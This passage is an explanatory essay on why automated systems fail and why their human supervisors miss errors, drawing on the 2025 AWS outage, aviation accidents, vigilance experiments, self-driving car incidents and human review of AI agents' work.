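A system with such a loop can still recover if the server answers new requests before retries, because the new requests then get answers in time and the retries die out. Another remedy is exponential backoff, in which a client waits longer before each new retry. This eliminates the failure in Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model, but Qian and colleagues warn that it does not always do so in practice. Real programs usually set a maximum wait, and the loop can continue once clients reach it.

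The 2026 paper's main case comes from a large commercial gaming platform. A manager program kept a minimum number of servers active. When an active server missed its heartbeats, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. After several servers crashed, the remaining ones were overloaded and missed heartbeats. The manager put them to sleep immediately, but their replacements took longer to wake. By the time the replacements were ready, they were too few for the load and missed heartbeats too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

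Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that delays each sleep command until the pending replacements are awake, and proved that the number of active servers always returns to the minimum. The proof applies to a simplified model in which crashes eventually stop and the overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. Overloaded servers drove the cycle, so the case adds a new symptom, oscillation, more than a new mechanism. Farahbakhsh and colleagues instead argue that the oscillation shows earlier researchers were wrong to equate metastable failure with overload.

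### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region started a series of failures that lasted more than 14 hours. AWS describes them in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, which gives all times in Pacific Daylight Time.

The first service to fail was DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Computers find it through DNS, the internet's address directory. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the servers that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, work independently in separate locations to put these plans into effect.

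An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one already in use. That night one Enactor passed the check but then met unusually long delays as it worked through its list of addresses. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere. As the second Enactor began to delete plans much older than its own, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the new plan there with its old one. The second Enactor's clean-up then deleted that old plan, although it was now in use, which left DynamoDB's address pointing to no servers at 11:48 PM.

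Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. The safeguard failed because the Enactor's check was correct when made but stale by the time the Enactor acted. AWS ran more than one Enactor to protect against losing one, but this redundancy also made the race possible.

The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so people had to repair it by hand. Engineers had traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 AM and restored all the records by 2:25 AM. This part of the outage lasted without a feedback loop, because the automation could not reverse the deletion.

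The next part of the failure did have a loop. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual computers, tracks its physical servers with a lease manager. The manager has to check each server every few minutes to keep its lease valid, and these checks depend on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases gradually expired. Virtual computers already running carried on, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

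When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 AM, the lease manager began to renew the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and retries added to the queue. The manager was making no progress, even though the database was working again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 AM and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 AM every server had a lease again. The lease manager's failure had continued for three hours after the database recovered, which was longer than the database outage.

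New virtual computers also need network settings, and the system that distributes them now had a large backlog. Until 10:36 AM, some new computers started without a working connection. Health checks for AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across many machines, failed when settings had not arrived and passed when they had, so automation kept removing healthy machines from service and putting them back. These changes overloaded the health-check system, and its delays set off automatic failovers that removed still more capacity. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off automatic failover, which returned the healthy machines to service and resolved the connection errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 PM. Engineers intervened while the network delays were still going on, so nobody can tell whether this loop would have continued after the delays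 ended.

Even AWS's Support Center failed because of an interaction. It moved to another region as planned, and its designers had built it to bypass an account-data system if that system didn't respond. But the system returned invalid data, so the bypass didn't trigger, and the Support Center blocked legitimate customers until 2:40 AM.

AWS says the event ended at 2:20 PM, but operators did not finish restoring clusters of Redshift, its data-analysis service, until 4:05 AM the next day. Before publishing its account, AWS switched off the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide. It planned to switch them back on only after fixing the race condition and adding protection against incorrect plans. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, and to make the network-settings system accept less work when its queue is long.

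The only measure AWS announced for the lease manager was a new set of recovery tests. Five months earlier, Isaacs and colleagues, several of them AWS employees, had published their method for finding this kind of collapse in advance. AWS didn't say in its account whether anyone had applied the method to the lease manager.

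## Why does automation surprise the people using it?

The engineers at AWS had hours to work out what their automation was doing, but an airline crew may have less than a minute, and may not realise there is a problem until the aircraft does something odd. An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. Much of the research on it comes from aviation, where flight recorders preserve what the machine did and what the crew said.

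### A gap between expectation and behaviour

Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings gave the standard account of automation surprise in 1997. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) describe how a surprise starts with an unnoticed misunderstanding, which leads the pilots to expect something different from what the automation will do. Pilots usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's unexpected behaviour rather than from their displays, for example when the aircraft flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and by then they may not have time to recover.

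Landman (2017) distinguishes surprise, a mismatch between new information and expectations, from startle, a physical reaction to something sudden or threatening. Automation can therefore surprise a pilot without startling them, for example when an event unfolds slowly.

According to Woods and Sarter, automation is most likely to surprise users when three conditions coincide: it acts without an immediate instruction, their mental model of how it works has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Suppose a radiator valve shuts itself off when the temperature drops suddenly, because that usually means a window is open. The owner comes home to a cold room and turns up the dial, but nothing happens. The valve acted without an instruction, the owner didn't know it had this function, and no light shows why it is off.

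Weak feedback also lets gaps in users' mental models persist. Sarter and Woods (1993) point out in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that users who cannot see what the automation is doing have little chance to learn from experience that they have misunderstood it.

### One window, two units

A mode is a setting that determines what a machine does with its user's commands. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the machine is in another, such as typing a password with caps lock on. A mode error probably caused the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992, which killed 87 of the 96 people on board.

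*Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes two ways a pilot could set the autopilot's descent, as a vertical speed in feet per minute or as a flight path angle in degrees. One knob set both values, one window displayed them, and pressing the knob switched between the two modes. The window left out the last two zeros of a vertical speed, so a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33", while a descent angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3". A label near the number showed which mode was active.

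The crew had planned to approach Strasbourg from the other direction but changed course to avoid a delay. The controller offered to guide them by radar to the start of the new approach, and the captain followed his directions with the autopilot in heading mode. As they flew there, the captain briefed the new approach, including its descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

The A320 paired heading with vertical speed and track with flight path angle, so a captain using the first pair had to switch to the second to descend by angle. The French Commission of Investigation found in its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) that the setting did not change between the final turn and the crash, and that it was almost certainly heading and vertical speed. If the captain dialled in 33 to get 3.3 degrees, he commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute instead of the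 roughly 800 the approach called for.

It was night and visibility was zero. After about 30 seconds, the captain said they needed to watch the descent. Fifteen seconds later, an automatic voice announced a height of 200 feet, and the aircraft hit a mountain. An aircraft descending at 3,300 feet a minute loses about 2,500 feet in 45 seconds. At 800 feet a minute, this one would have lost 600 feet and passed roughly 1,800 feet above the point of impact.

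The autopilot appears to have carried out its instruction exactly. Woods and Sarter often heard designers defend systems involved in such accidents by saying the systems "performed as designed". Only two of the three conditions clearly applied at Strasbourg, because the descent followed an immediate instruction from the crew. Surprises are most likely when all three conditions hold, but they can also occur when only some do.

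The pilots also had little experience on the A320, with 162 hours for the captain and 61 for the copilot. Air Inter, the airline, had not fitted the aircraft with a ground proximity warning system. According to the FAA's account, the pilots barely communicated, omitted required callouts, and neglected the descent while concentrating on lining up with the runway.

The Commission of Investigation did not prove that the pilots confused the modes, and it could not rule out a fault in the button or a corruption of the number on its way from the display to the autopilot. Either would make the crash partly a component failure, though the FAA's summary calls such a fault very improbable. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, the commission believed that the design of the controls could have contributed even if there was such a fault.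 The commission recommended an unambiguous display. On later versions, the same vertical speed appears as "-3300".

### Modes that change indirectly

At Strasbourg, the mode probably stayed the same when the crew thought they had changed it. A mode can also change when the crew did not intend it to. In an indirect mode change, the automation switches modes because of its own logic, the state of the aircraft or an input the pilot made for another purpose.

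Sarter and Woods use the crash of another A320, at Bangalore in 1990, as an example. The aircraft had a mode called "open descent", in which the engines go to idle, the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, and programmed altitude limits don't apply. Pilots could activate this mode in three ways, two of which involved pulling a knob. The third was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude previously set. This activated open descent because the automation had already switched to a mode for levelling off.

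In their reconstruction, the pilot selected a lower altitude without realising that the aircraft was inside this 200-foot band. He did not expect the mode to change, so he had no particular reason to check the mode display. The engines went to idle and the aircraft descended too fast. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but it was too late for the engines to recover from idle.

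The same action by the pilot had different results at 190 and 210 feet from the aircraft's target. To predict the result, he needed to know that the band existed and that he was in it.

### What pilots know about their automation

In a study reported in 1993, Sarter and Woods tested whether such gaps are common. They asked 20 airline pilots to fly a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in such highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training on the aircraft. An instructor played the copilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer recorded what the pilots did and said. Sarter and Woods chose the tasks to probe misunderstandings they had found in earlier surveys and observations.

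Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. Pilots had much more difficulty handling unusual situations and answering questions about what the automation would do next.

| Task or question | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| How would you abort a take-off at 40 knots? | 16 did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle |
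| Which two mode indications will appear during take-off? | 15 could not name both |
| At what altitude does the go-around mode become available? | 15 did not know |
| How can you leave the approach mode once it has captured the landing signals? | 17 could not name all three ways, and 7 knew none |
| Start an automatic approach | 8 forgot to set a lower altitude first, and the aircraft did not descend |

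Pulling the levers back without disconnecting the automatic throttle could be dangerous, because below 64 knots the automatic throttle pushes them forward again. Four pilots said they would disconnect it, but one of them thought this was merely standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

In another test, the researchers cut off the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and two indications disappeared from the pilot's display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice.

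These counts don't show how often pilots make such errors in flight, because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases. The pilots also described how they would abort the take-off instead of performing it. Some argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand, but Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the levers to move would react in time. The study is better evidence that pilots who are competent in daily work can still have large gaps in their mental models, as when one participant remarked, "I never knew that I did not know this."

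A later and larger study by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, found the same thing. It analysed 178 questionnaires in which airline pilots explained events where properly working automation had surprised a crew. When an autopilot overshot the radio beam leading to the runway after a sharp turn, 83% of pilots gave only acceptable explanations. That event is easy to understand because a pilot flying by hand can also overshoot the beam. The share fell to 21% when a correctly programmed aircraft missed the altitude limits on its descent, an event that depends on calculations the flight computer does not show. About half the pilots could explain a scenario resembling Bangalore, in which a pilot entered a new altitude just as the aircraft was about to level off and the aircraft kept climbing.

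Mauro and colleagues found no significant link between these results and a pilot's years of flying, flight hours or experience with automation. Yet experience did help with some simulator tasks. All six trainees had difficulty using the flight computer to follow a particular radio bearing, compared with half of the experienced pilots. Pilots may learn to avoid awkward modes without learning how they work, which would explain both results. Sarter and Woods found that pilots stay proficient in only some of the available modes.

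### How often surprises happen

In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each was surprised by automation about three times a year on ordinary flights. The typical pilot made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise every 110 flights. Pilots with less flying experience reported more surprises, as did those using more complex modes or working more than eight hours at a stretch.

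*Models of Automation Surprise* (de Boer and Dekker, 2017) used the same survey and reported that about 90% of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one damaged an aircraft. The frequency of surprises is uncertain because the pilots volunteered and relied on memory. Pilots who had a surprise to report may have been more likely to respond, while pilots cannot report a misunderstanding they never discovered.

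The problem has lasted for decades. In 1996, an FAA team found that pilots were often surprised by their equipment's behaviour and unaware of its mode. When the FAA began a new study ten years later, incident reports suggested that crews still had trouble with automation (Flight Safety Foundation, 2006).

### Three accidents with different gaps

In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro found that pilots' incident reports describe automation unexpectedly giving alerts, moving the controls or disconnecting. Three well-known accidents show how much the gap between what pilots expect and what automation does can vary.

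Air France 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight-control law, the rules computers use to turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, also changed. The normal law prevents a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back, but the law that replaced it doesn't. The pilot at the controls pulled back, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. If he was relying on the normal law's stall protection, this was a mode error, but nobody can establish what he believed.

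On Asiana 214, a Boeing 777 that crashed while landing at San Francisco in 2013, the automatic throttle stayed on but no longer controlled the speed. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot selected a mode that made it start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. As at Bangalore, an action taken for one purpose also changed a mode, this time putting the automatic throttle into "hold", which leaves the levers where they are. The pilot expected it to maintain the approach speed, as it does in other modes, but the levers stayed at idle and the aircraft became too slow to reach the runway.

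The Boeing 737 MAX accidents involved a function that operated without the pilots' instruction. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it so that the new aircraft would handle like the previous 737. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, reconstructs the first crash, Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia in October 2018.

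A faulty sensor on the left side of the aircraft was giving a false angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of an imminent stall, and it kept shaking throughout the flight. Seconds after the shaking began, alerts showed that the left and right instruments were giving different airspeeds and altitudes. The 737 has largely separate instruments for each pilot, and the crew had to work out which set was wrong.

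When the crew retracted the flaps, they unknowingly armed MCAS, which was using data from the same faulty sensor and began to push the nose down. After each of 21 activations, the captain used a thumb switch to bring the stabiliser back, but he never mentioned this to the first officer. Then he handed over the controls. The first officer did not correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

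The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, supposedly knew about it and had reviewed how to disable it. So a missing fact in the pilots' mental model cannot fully explain both accidents. The Lion Air pilots were already confused before MCAS activated, and Barshi and colleagues emphasise that the alarms and the fear of a stall would have affected their ability to reason.

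The surprises in these three accidents call for different remedies. The Air France crew needed to know which protection they had lost, and the Asiana pilot needed to know that a mode had stopped controlling his speed. A better mode display might have helped both, but it would not have shown the Lion Air crew which sensor was faulty. Their accident began with a component failure, which became much more dangerous because one sensor affected both the warnings and MCAS.

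### Explanation or relabelling?

Critics argue that some of the terms in this research merely rename the error. For example, the FAA attributes the steep descent at Strasbourg partly to "a loss of situational awareness", meaning that the pilots no longer understood what was happening around them. But the main evidence that they had lost awareness is that they did not correct the descent, so using that loss to explain the descent is circular.

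De Boer and Dekker argue that terms such as "complacency", "automation bias" and "lack of situational awareness" explain nothing and only blame the operator. They used a survey of pilots to compare two theories. One holds that surprises come from too much trust in automation and too little attention, the other that they come from people trying to make sense of a complex system. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said it had not changed their trust in the automation. Most had noticed the problem themselves. Pilots cited too much trust in 38 cases and loss of situation awareness in 25.

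De Boer and Dekker conclude that the second theory fits better, but the survey is a weak test of it. Pilots may be reluctant to call themselves complacent. In 63% of cases, they named a system malfunction as a cause. De Boer and Dekker interpret these answers as misunderstandings by the pilots, because real malfunctions are rare in aviation. But some of the pilots may have been right, so this interpretation assumes part of what de Boer and Dekker wanted to show.

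The objection also applies to Sarter and Woods, who attribute many of the errors in their simulator to "a lack of mode awareness". But their evidence is better than the label, because they asked pilots what they expected before the automation acted. A pilot who predicts the wrong mode has a gap in his mental model even if nothing then goes wrong.

Barshi and colleagues go further by describing confusion as a mismatch between two models, one of the machine and one of what its user understands. Let *s* be the actual state of the machine and *v(s)* what the user can tell about it. The user can predict the effect of an action only if, for any two states *s₁* and *s₂*,

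*v(s₁) = v(s₂)* implies *v(s₁ after the action) = v(s₂ after the action)*.

In other words, if two states look the same, the same action must have the same visible effect in both.

The 737 MAX did not meet this condition. If the autopilot wrongly moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, pulling back on the control column operated a switch that stopped the movement. Pulling back did not stop MCAS, because its designers intended it to work while the pilot was pulling and had disabled the switch for MCAS. The two situations could look the same to the pilot. Engineers can find this conflict in the design without waiting for an accident or judging a pilot's awareness, and they have software that can search for such conflicts.

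Barshi and colleagues did their analysis after both crashes, when they already knew which part of the aircraft to model. They argue that designers could use the same method beforehand, but their paper does not show that it would have picked out this conflict from all the others in an airliner.

The result also depends on what the analyst assumes the user will notice. At Strasbourg, the display did distinguish the two modes, with a decimal point in one and a label naming the mode. The A320 meets the condition only if the analyst assumes that pilots always notice these details. Designers can test this assumption by asking pilots to predict what the automation will do, as Sarter and Woods did. They also have to decide which conflicts matter most, since pilots recover from nearly all their surprises without harm.

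## Why do supervisors miss machine errors?

Pilots usually notice an automation surprise because the aircraft does something they can see or feel. Many people who supervise machines get no such signal. They have to spot rare errors in a system that is nearly always right. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, suggested that they miss errors because automation tends to create a job that nobody could do well, rather than because they are careless.

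### The work that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants where operators who had once controlled the process by hand now watched a computer do it. Designers often automate because they think people are unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so operators must handle the rest, which usually includes emergencies.

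Operators also get less practice at handling machine errors. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so after years of watching, an expert may perform like a beginner when taking over. By then the plant is behaving strangely, and controlling it takes more than average skill. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that those who worked by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. Someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

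Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch something effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Keeping a log doesn't solve the problem, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it. If a tank has a slow leak, the controller may pump in more water, and the operator sees a normal level until the pump can no longer keep up.

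Bainbridge saw a more serious problem when a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then asks a person to check them. The operator can't repeat the computer's work in the time available, so he can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. The check therefore depends on the same human judgement that the company had thought inadequate.

Since better automation gives operators less practice, Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems may need the most investment in training. Her paper is largely an argument that draws on other people's studies, but later experiments have tested parts of it.

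### Experiments on complacency

Researchers call it complacency when people check a machine too little, and automation bias when they accept its output too readily. De Boer and Dekker objected that such terms only relabel the error. An experiment can avoid this objection by changing how the machine behaves and counting the errors people miss.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three jobs in a simple flight simulation. The participants used a joystick to keep a target centred, kept two fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised a program that monitored four gauges. Every ten minutes, 16 faults appeared on the gauges. The program fixed most of them, and participants had ten seconds to catch each of the others.

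For one group, the program's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half of the group, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between 14 and 9. From the second block onwards, this group did better. It was soon catching more than 80% of the faults that the program missed, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up.

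Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the program missed two faults or seven every ten minutes. The experiment therefore shows that people watch less closely when the machine's performance never changes, but it does not show that they watch a better machine less closely.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the same effect in 40 people after about 20 minutes. The effect vanished when monitoring the gauges was the only task, and people then detected failures very well, however reliable the program was. This suggests that people with other work had shifted their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers even told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but also to catch whatever the program missed. Many real supervisors get similar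 instructions.

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments on how performance changes as a machine takes over more of a job, from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The relation was measured by a rank correlation, which is +1 if more automation always goes with better performance, −1 if it always goes with worse performance, and 0 if there is no consistent relation. The average correlation was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to take over.

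In the six experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action, these figures were +0.68 and −0.90. People seem to stay better prepared if they still make the decision themselves. But the −0.90 comes from only two or three experiments, because the others did not test a return to manual work. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in a complex workplace, partly because they share Perrow's view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

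### Rare errors are easier to miss

The gauges in Parasuraman's experiments failed every few minutes. Many real machines fail far less often, and experiments on visual search suggest that rarer errors are harder to catch.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping pictures of other objects. People missed the tool much more often when it was rarely present. WBUR (2011) reported an example that Wolfe gave in a talk, based on laboratory results. A typical searcher misses about four of 20 X-rays of bags with weapons when they are in a stack of 40, but eight or nine when the same 20 are in a stack of 1,000.

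Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied much rarer targets in millions of searches by people playing a game. Players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found these 30 kinds only 27% of the time, but found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

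The table applies these rates to 10,000 bags. The first two rows use Wolfe's example and the last two use the game.

| Share of bags with the item | Bags with the item | Share missed | Number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| 2% | 200 | 40–45% | 80–90 |
| 1% | 100 | 8% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 73% | about 7 |

In the game, an item that was ten times rarer got past the players almost as often. Suppose a company replaces a machine that errs in 1% of cases with one that errs in 0.1%. The number of errors its supervisors miss would fall tenfold if they still caught 92% of them, but would hardly fall if their detection rate dropped as it did in the game. A safety calculation that combines the machine's error rate with a fixed human miss rate will therefore be too optimistic.

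The size of the effect in other work is uncertain. Players had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, also found that many misses were hasty answers. People who rarely see a target get used to answering "no" quickly, and when participants could correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. A supervisor who realises the mistake a second later can correct it only if the machine has not yet acted.

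Professionals miss rare targets too. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher puts the miss rate in breast cancer screening at 20% to 30% and estimates that rarity may account for about half of those misses. He adds that people have little voluntary control over this effect of rarity, so telling them the search is important doesn't help much.

### The Tempe crash

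On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that several design decisions had made the operator the last safeguard.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. With each change it discarded its record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. When it finally detected the danger, it delayed braking for one second. Engineers had built in this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking system, but Uber had disabled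 it whenever the self-driving software was in control because the two systems might have interfered.

The Uber operator was looking at her phone until about a second before the collision. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency.

Uber's delay prevented needless braking, and disabling the Volvo's system prevented two sets of brake commands from conflicting, as the instructions from TCAS and the controller did at Überlingen. But both decisions made the car more dependent on an alert human while it behaved the same way for hours, the conditions in which the experiments found people least alert. The operator's phone use went well beyond the lapses in those experiments, so we cannot tell from the crash how an ordinary supervisor would have done. The design would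 have given such a supervisor little help, though, since the software gave the operator almost no warning.

### One supervisor, many machines

Uber had one person watching each car. Companies that run driverless taxis save money by having a few people help many cars. A car sends them a request for advice when its software can't resolve a situation.

Suppose that each of 1,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds. The work amounts to

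1,000 × 30 seconds = 30,000 seconds per hour,

and 30,000 / 3,600 is about 8.3, so the requests keep about 8 people busy. A staff of ten could cope. If requests increase tenfold, they need about 83 people.

With only ten people on duty, the result depends on what the cars do while they wait. If each car stops until it gets an answer, the queue eventually levels off, because a stopped car makes no new requests. Ten people can answer 1,200 requests an hour, and each moving car makes ten, so only 120 cars can keep moving. Within about half an hour, the other 880 would be standing still, each waiting about 44 minutes for an answer. After the surge ended, the staff would need more than an hour and a half to clear the queue.

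A company can prepare for ordinary variation in requests by adding a few people. This doesn't work if one event confuses all the cars at once, just as a second identical computer doesn't protect against a software error.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. News reports and videos showed Waymo's driverless taxis standing at junctions and blocking traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut caused a surge in these requests, and the backlog delayed the answers and added to the congestion.

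Waymo also said that its cars had crossed thousands of dark junctions that day, so most of the cars could handle the situation on their own. The extra check was a precaution, and it caused little trouble when few cars needed it at once. Waymo planned to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer checks. This would reduce requests in the next power cut, but another event that affects the whole fleet could produce the same queue.

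### Reviewing the work of AI systems

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to people who review the work of AI agents, programs that carry out long chains of tasks. It cites Google's statement that AI now generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but Li and colleagues point out that a reviewer may not have the information needed to provide it.

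Their argument resembles the condition that Barshi and colleagues set for a display. If correct and faulty work leave exactly the same record, a reviewer who reads only the record must give both the same verdict, and adding reviewers who read the same record won't help. For example, a false citation can look exactly like a real one. Early in 2026, about one in 277 biomedical papers cited a work that doesn't exist. Even a careful reader can find such an error only by looking for the cited work.

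Li and colleagues also calculate how often someone should check a long task. Let *p* be the chance that the agent gets a step right if all the earlier steps were right. The chance that *L* steps in a row are right is then *p* to the power of *L*. To keep this above a target *τ*, the longest permissible stretch between checks is

*L* = ln *τ* / ln *p*, rounded down.

If *p* is 95% and the target is 50%, a check has to come at least every 13 steps. Raising *p* to 99% extends this to 68 steps.

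A task of 100 steps therefore needs eight checks in the first case. Li and colleagues assume for illustration that each check corrects a faulty stretch 99% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the eight leaves an error is at most 3.8%. If reviewers caught only 80%, as in Wolfe's example with frequent weapons, that limit would rise to about 56%. The formula also assumes that the reviewer's catch rate is fixed. If reviewers miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, some of the benefit of a better agent will disappear, as it did with the rarest items in the game.

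Letting the AI explain its work may not solve this. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, warn that detailed explanations can overload reviewers and make them more inclined to accept the answer. They also expect people who supervise several agents to struggle with the number of plausible options and to lose the expertise they need to judge them. Their paper reviews earlier work, and Li and colleagues offer a theory, so neither measures how many agent errors a reviewer catches. The older experiments give good reason to expect the same weaknesses, but they used bags and gauges, so they are a poor guide to exactly how often reviewers miss agent errors.

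### What improves monitoring

Reducing the supervisor's other work has the clearest support, since the effect of constant reliability disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch. But monitoring is tiring even when it is the only task. In a simulator, people who spent 40 minutes watching for hazards that a partly automated car might not handle detected fewer of them as time passed, and reported high workload and stress. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on such cars as mixed: some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often, and others did not. A supervisor with no other work will probably do better for a while, and then need a break.

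*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners. Training still helps with the skills people need once they have noticed a fault, which are the other half of Bainbridge's problem. She recommended short periods of manual control in every shift, or practice in a simulator if that isn't possible.

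In the other half of their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had participants do a task by hand for ten minutes, leave it to the computer for ten, and then take it back. Participants performed no worse after taking it back than before. Ten minutes is too short for a skill to fade, so this result supports regular handovers without contradicting Bainbridge.

Accountability should work by giving supervisors a reason to look harder, but experiments with rewards suggest that such incentives have a limited effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. But when reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger.

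Having a second person check is less help than it seems. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried seven remedies for missed targets, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of searches with many targets and telling people after each whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, which in radiology can mean further tests for a healthy patient.

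Newer experiments mixed test cases with known answers among the ordinary ones, again with feedback, and people missed fewer rare targets. The benefit for each kind of target depended on how often that kind appeared in the tests. Organisations that review AI output could plant known errors in the same way, but this would mostly train reviewers to find the kinds of error somebody had anticipated. Bainbridge saw the same limit in simulators, which cannot reproduce an unknown fault. She also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

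None of these measures gives a supervisor more time. Bainbridge thought a manual shutdown was acceptable if the process could safely run for several minutes while the operator worked out what was wrong. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

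## What changes when machines act faster than people can respond?

If there is no automatic response of the kind Bainbridge wanted, the harm from a failing machine depends on how fast it does damage and how long people take to stop it. Scharre calls this the system's damage potential: the damage it could do, once it starts to fail, before a person can correct it. He describes it in words, but its simplest form is

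damage potential = harm per unit of time × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act).

Suppose the supervisor of a self-driving car needs two seconds to take over. A faulty car moving at 2 metres per second travels 4 metres in that time, but at 30 metres per second it travels 60 metres. Scharre calls the chance to grab the wheel at motorway speed in dense traffic "merely the illusion of control", particularly if the person isn't paying attention. A human who is officially on the loop may therefore be unable to intervene in practice.

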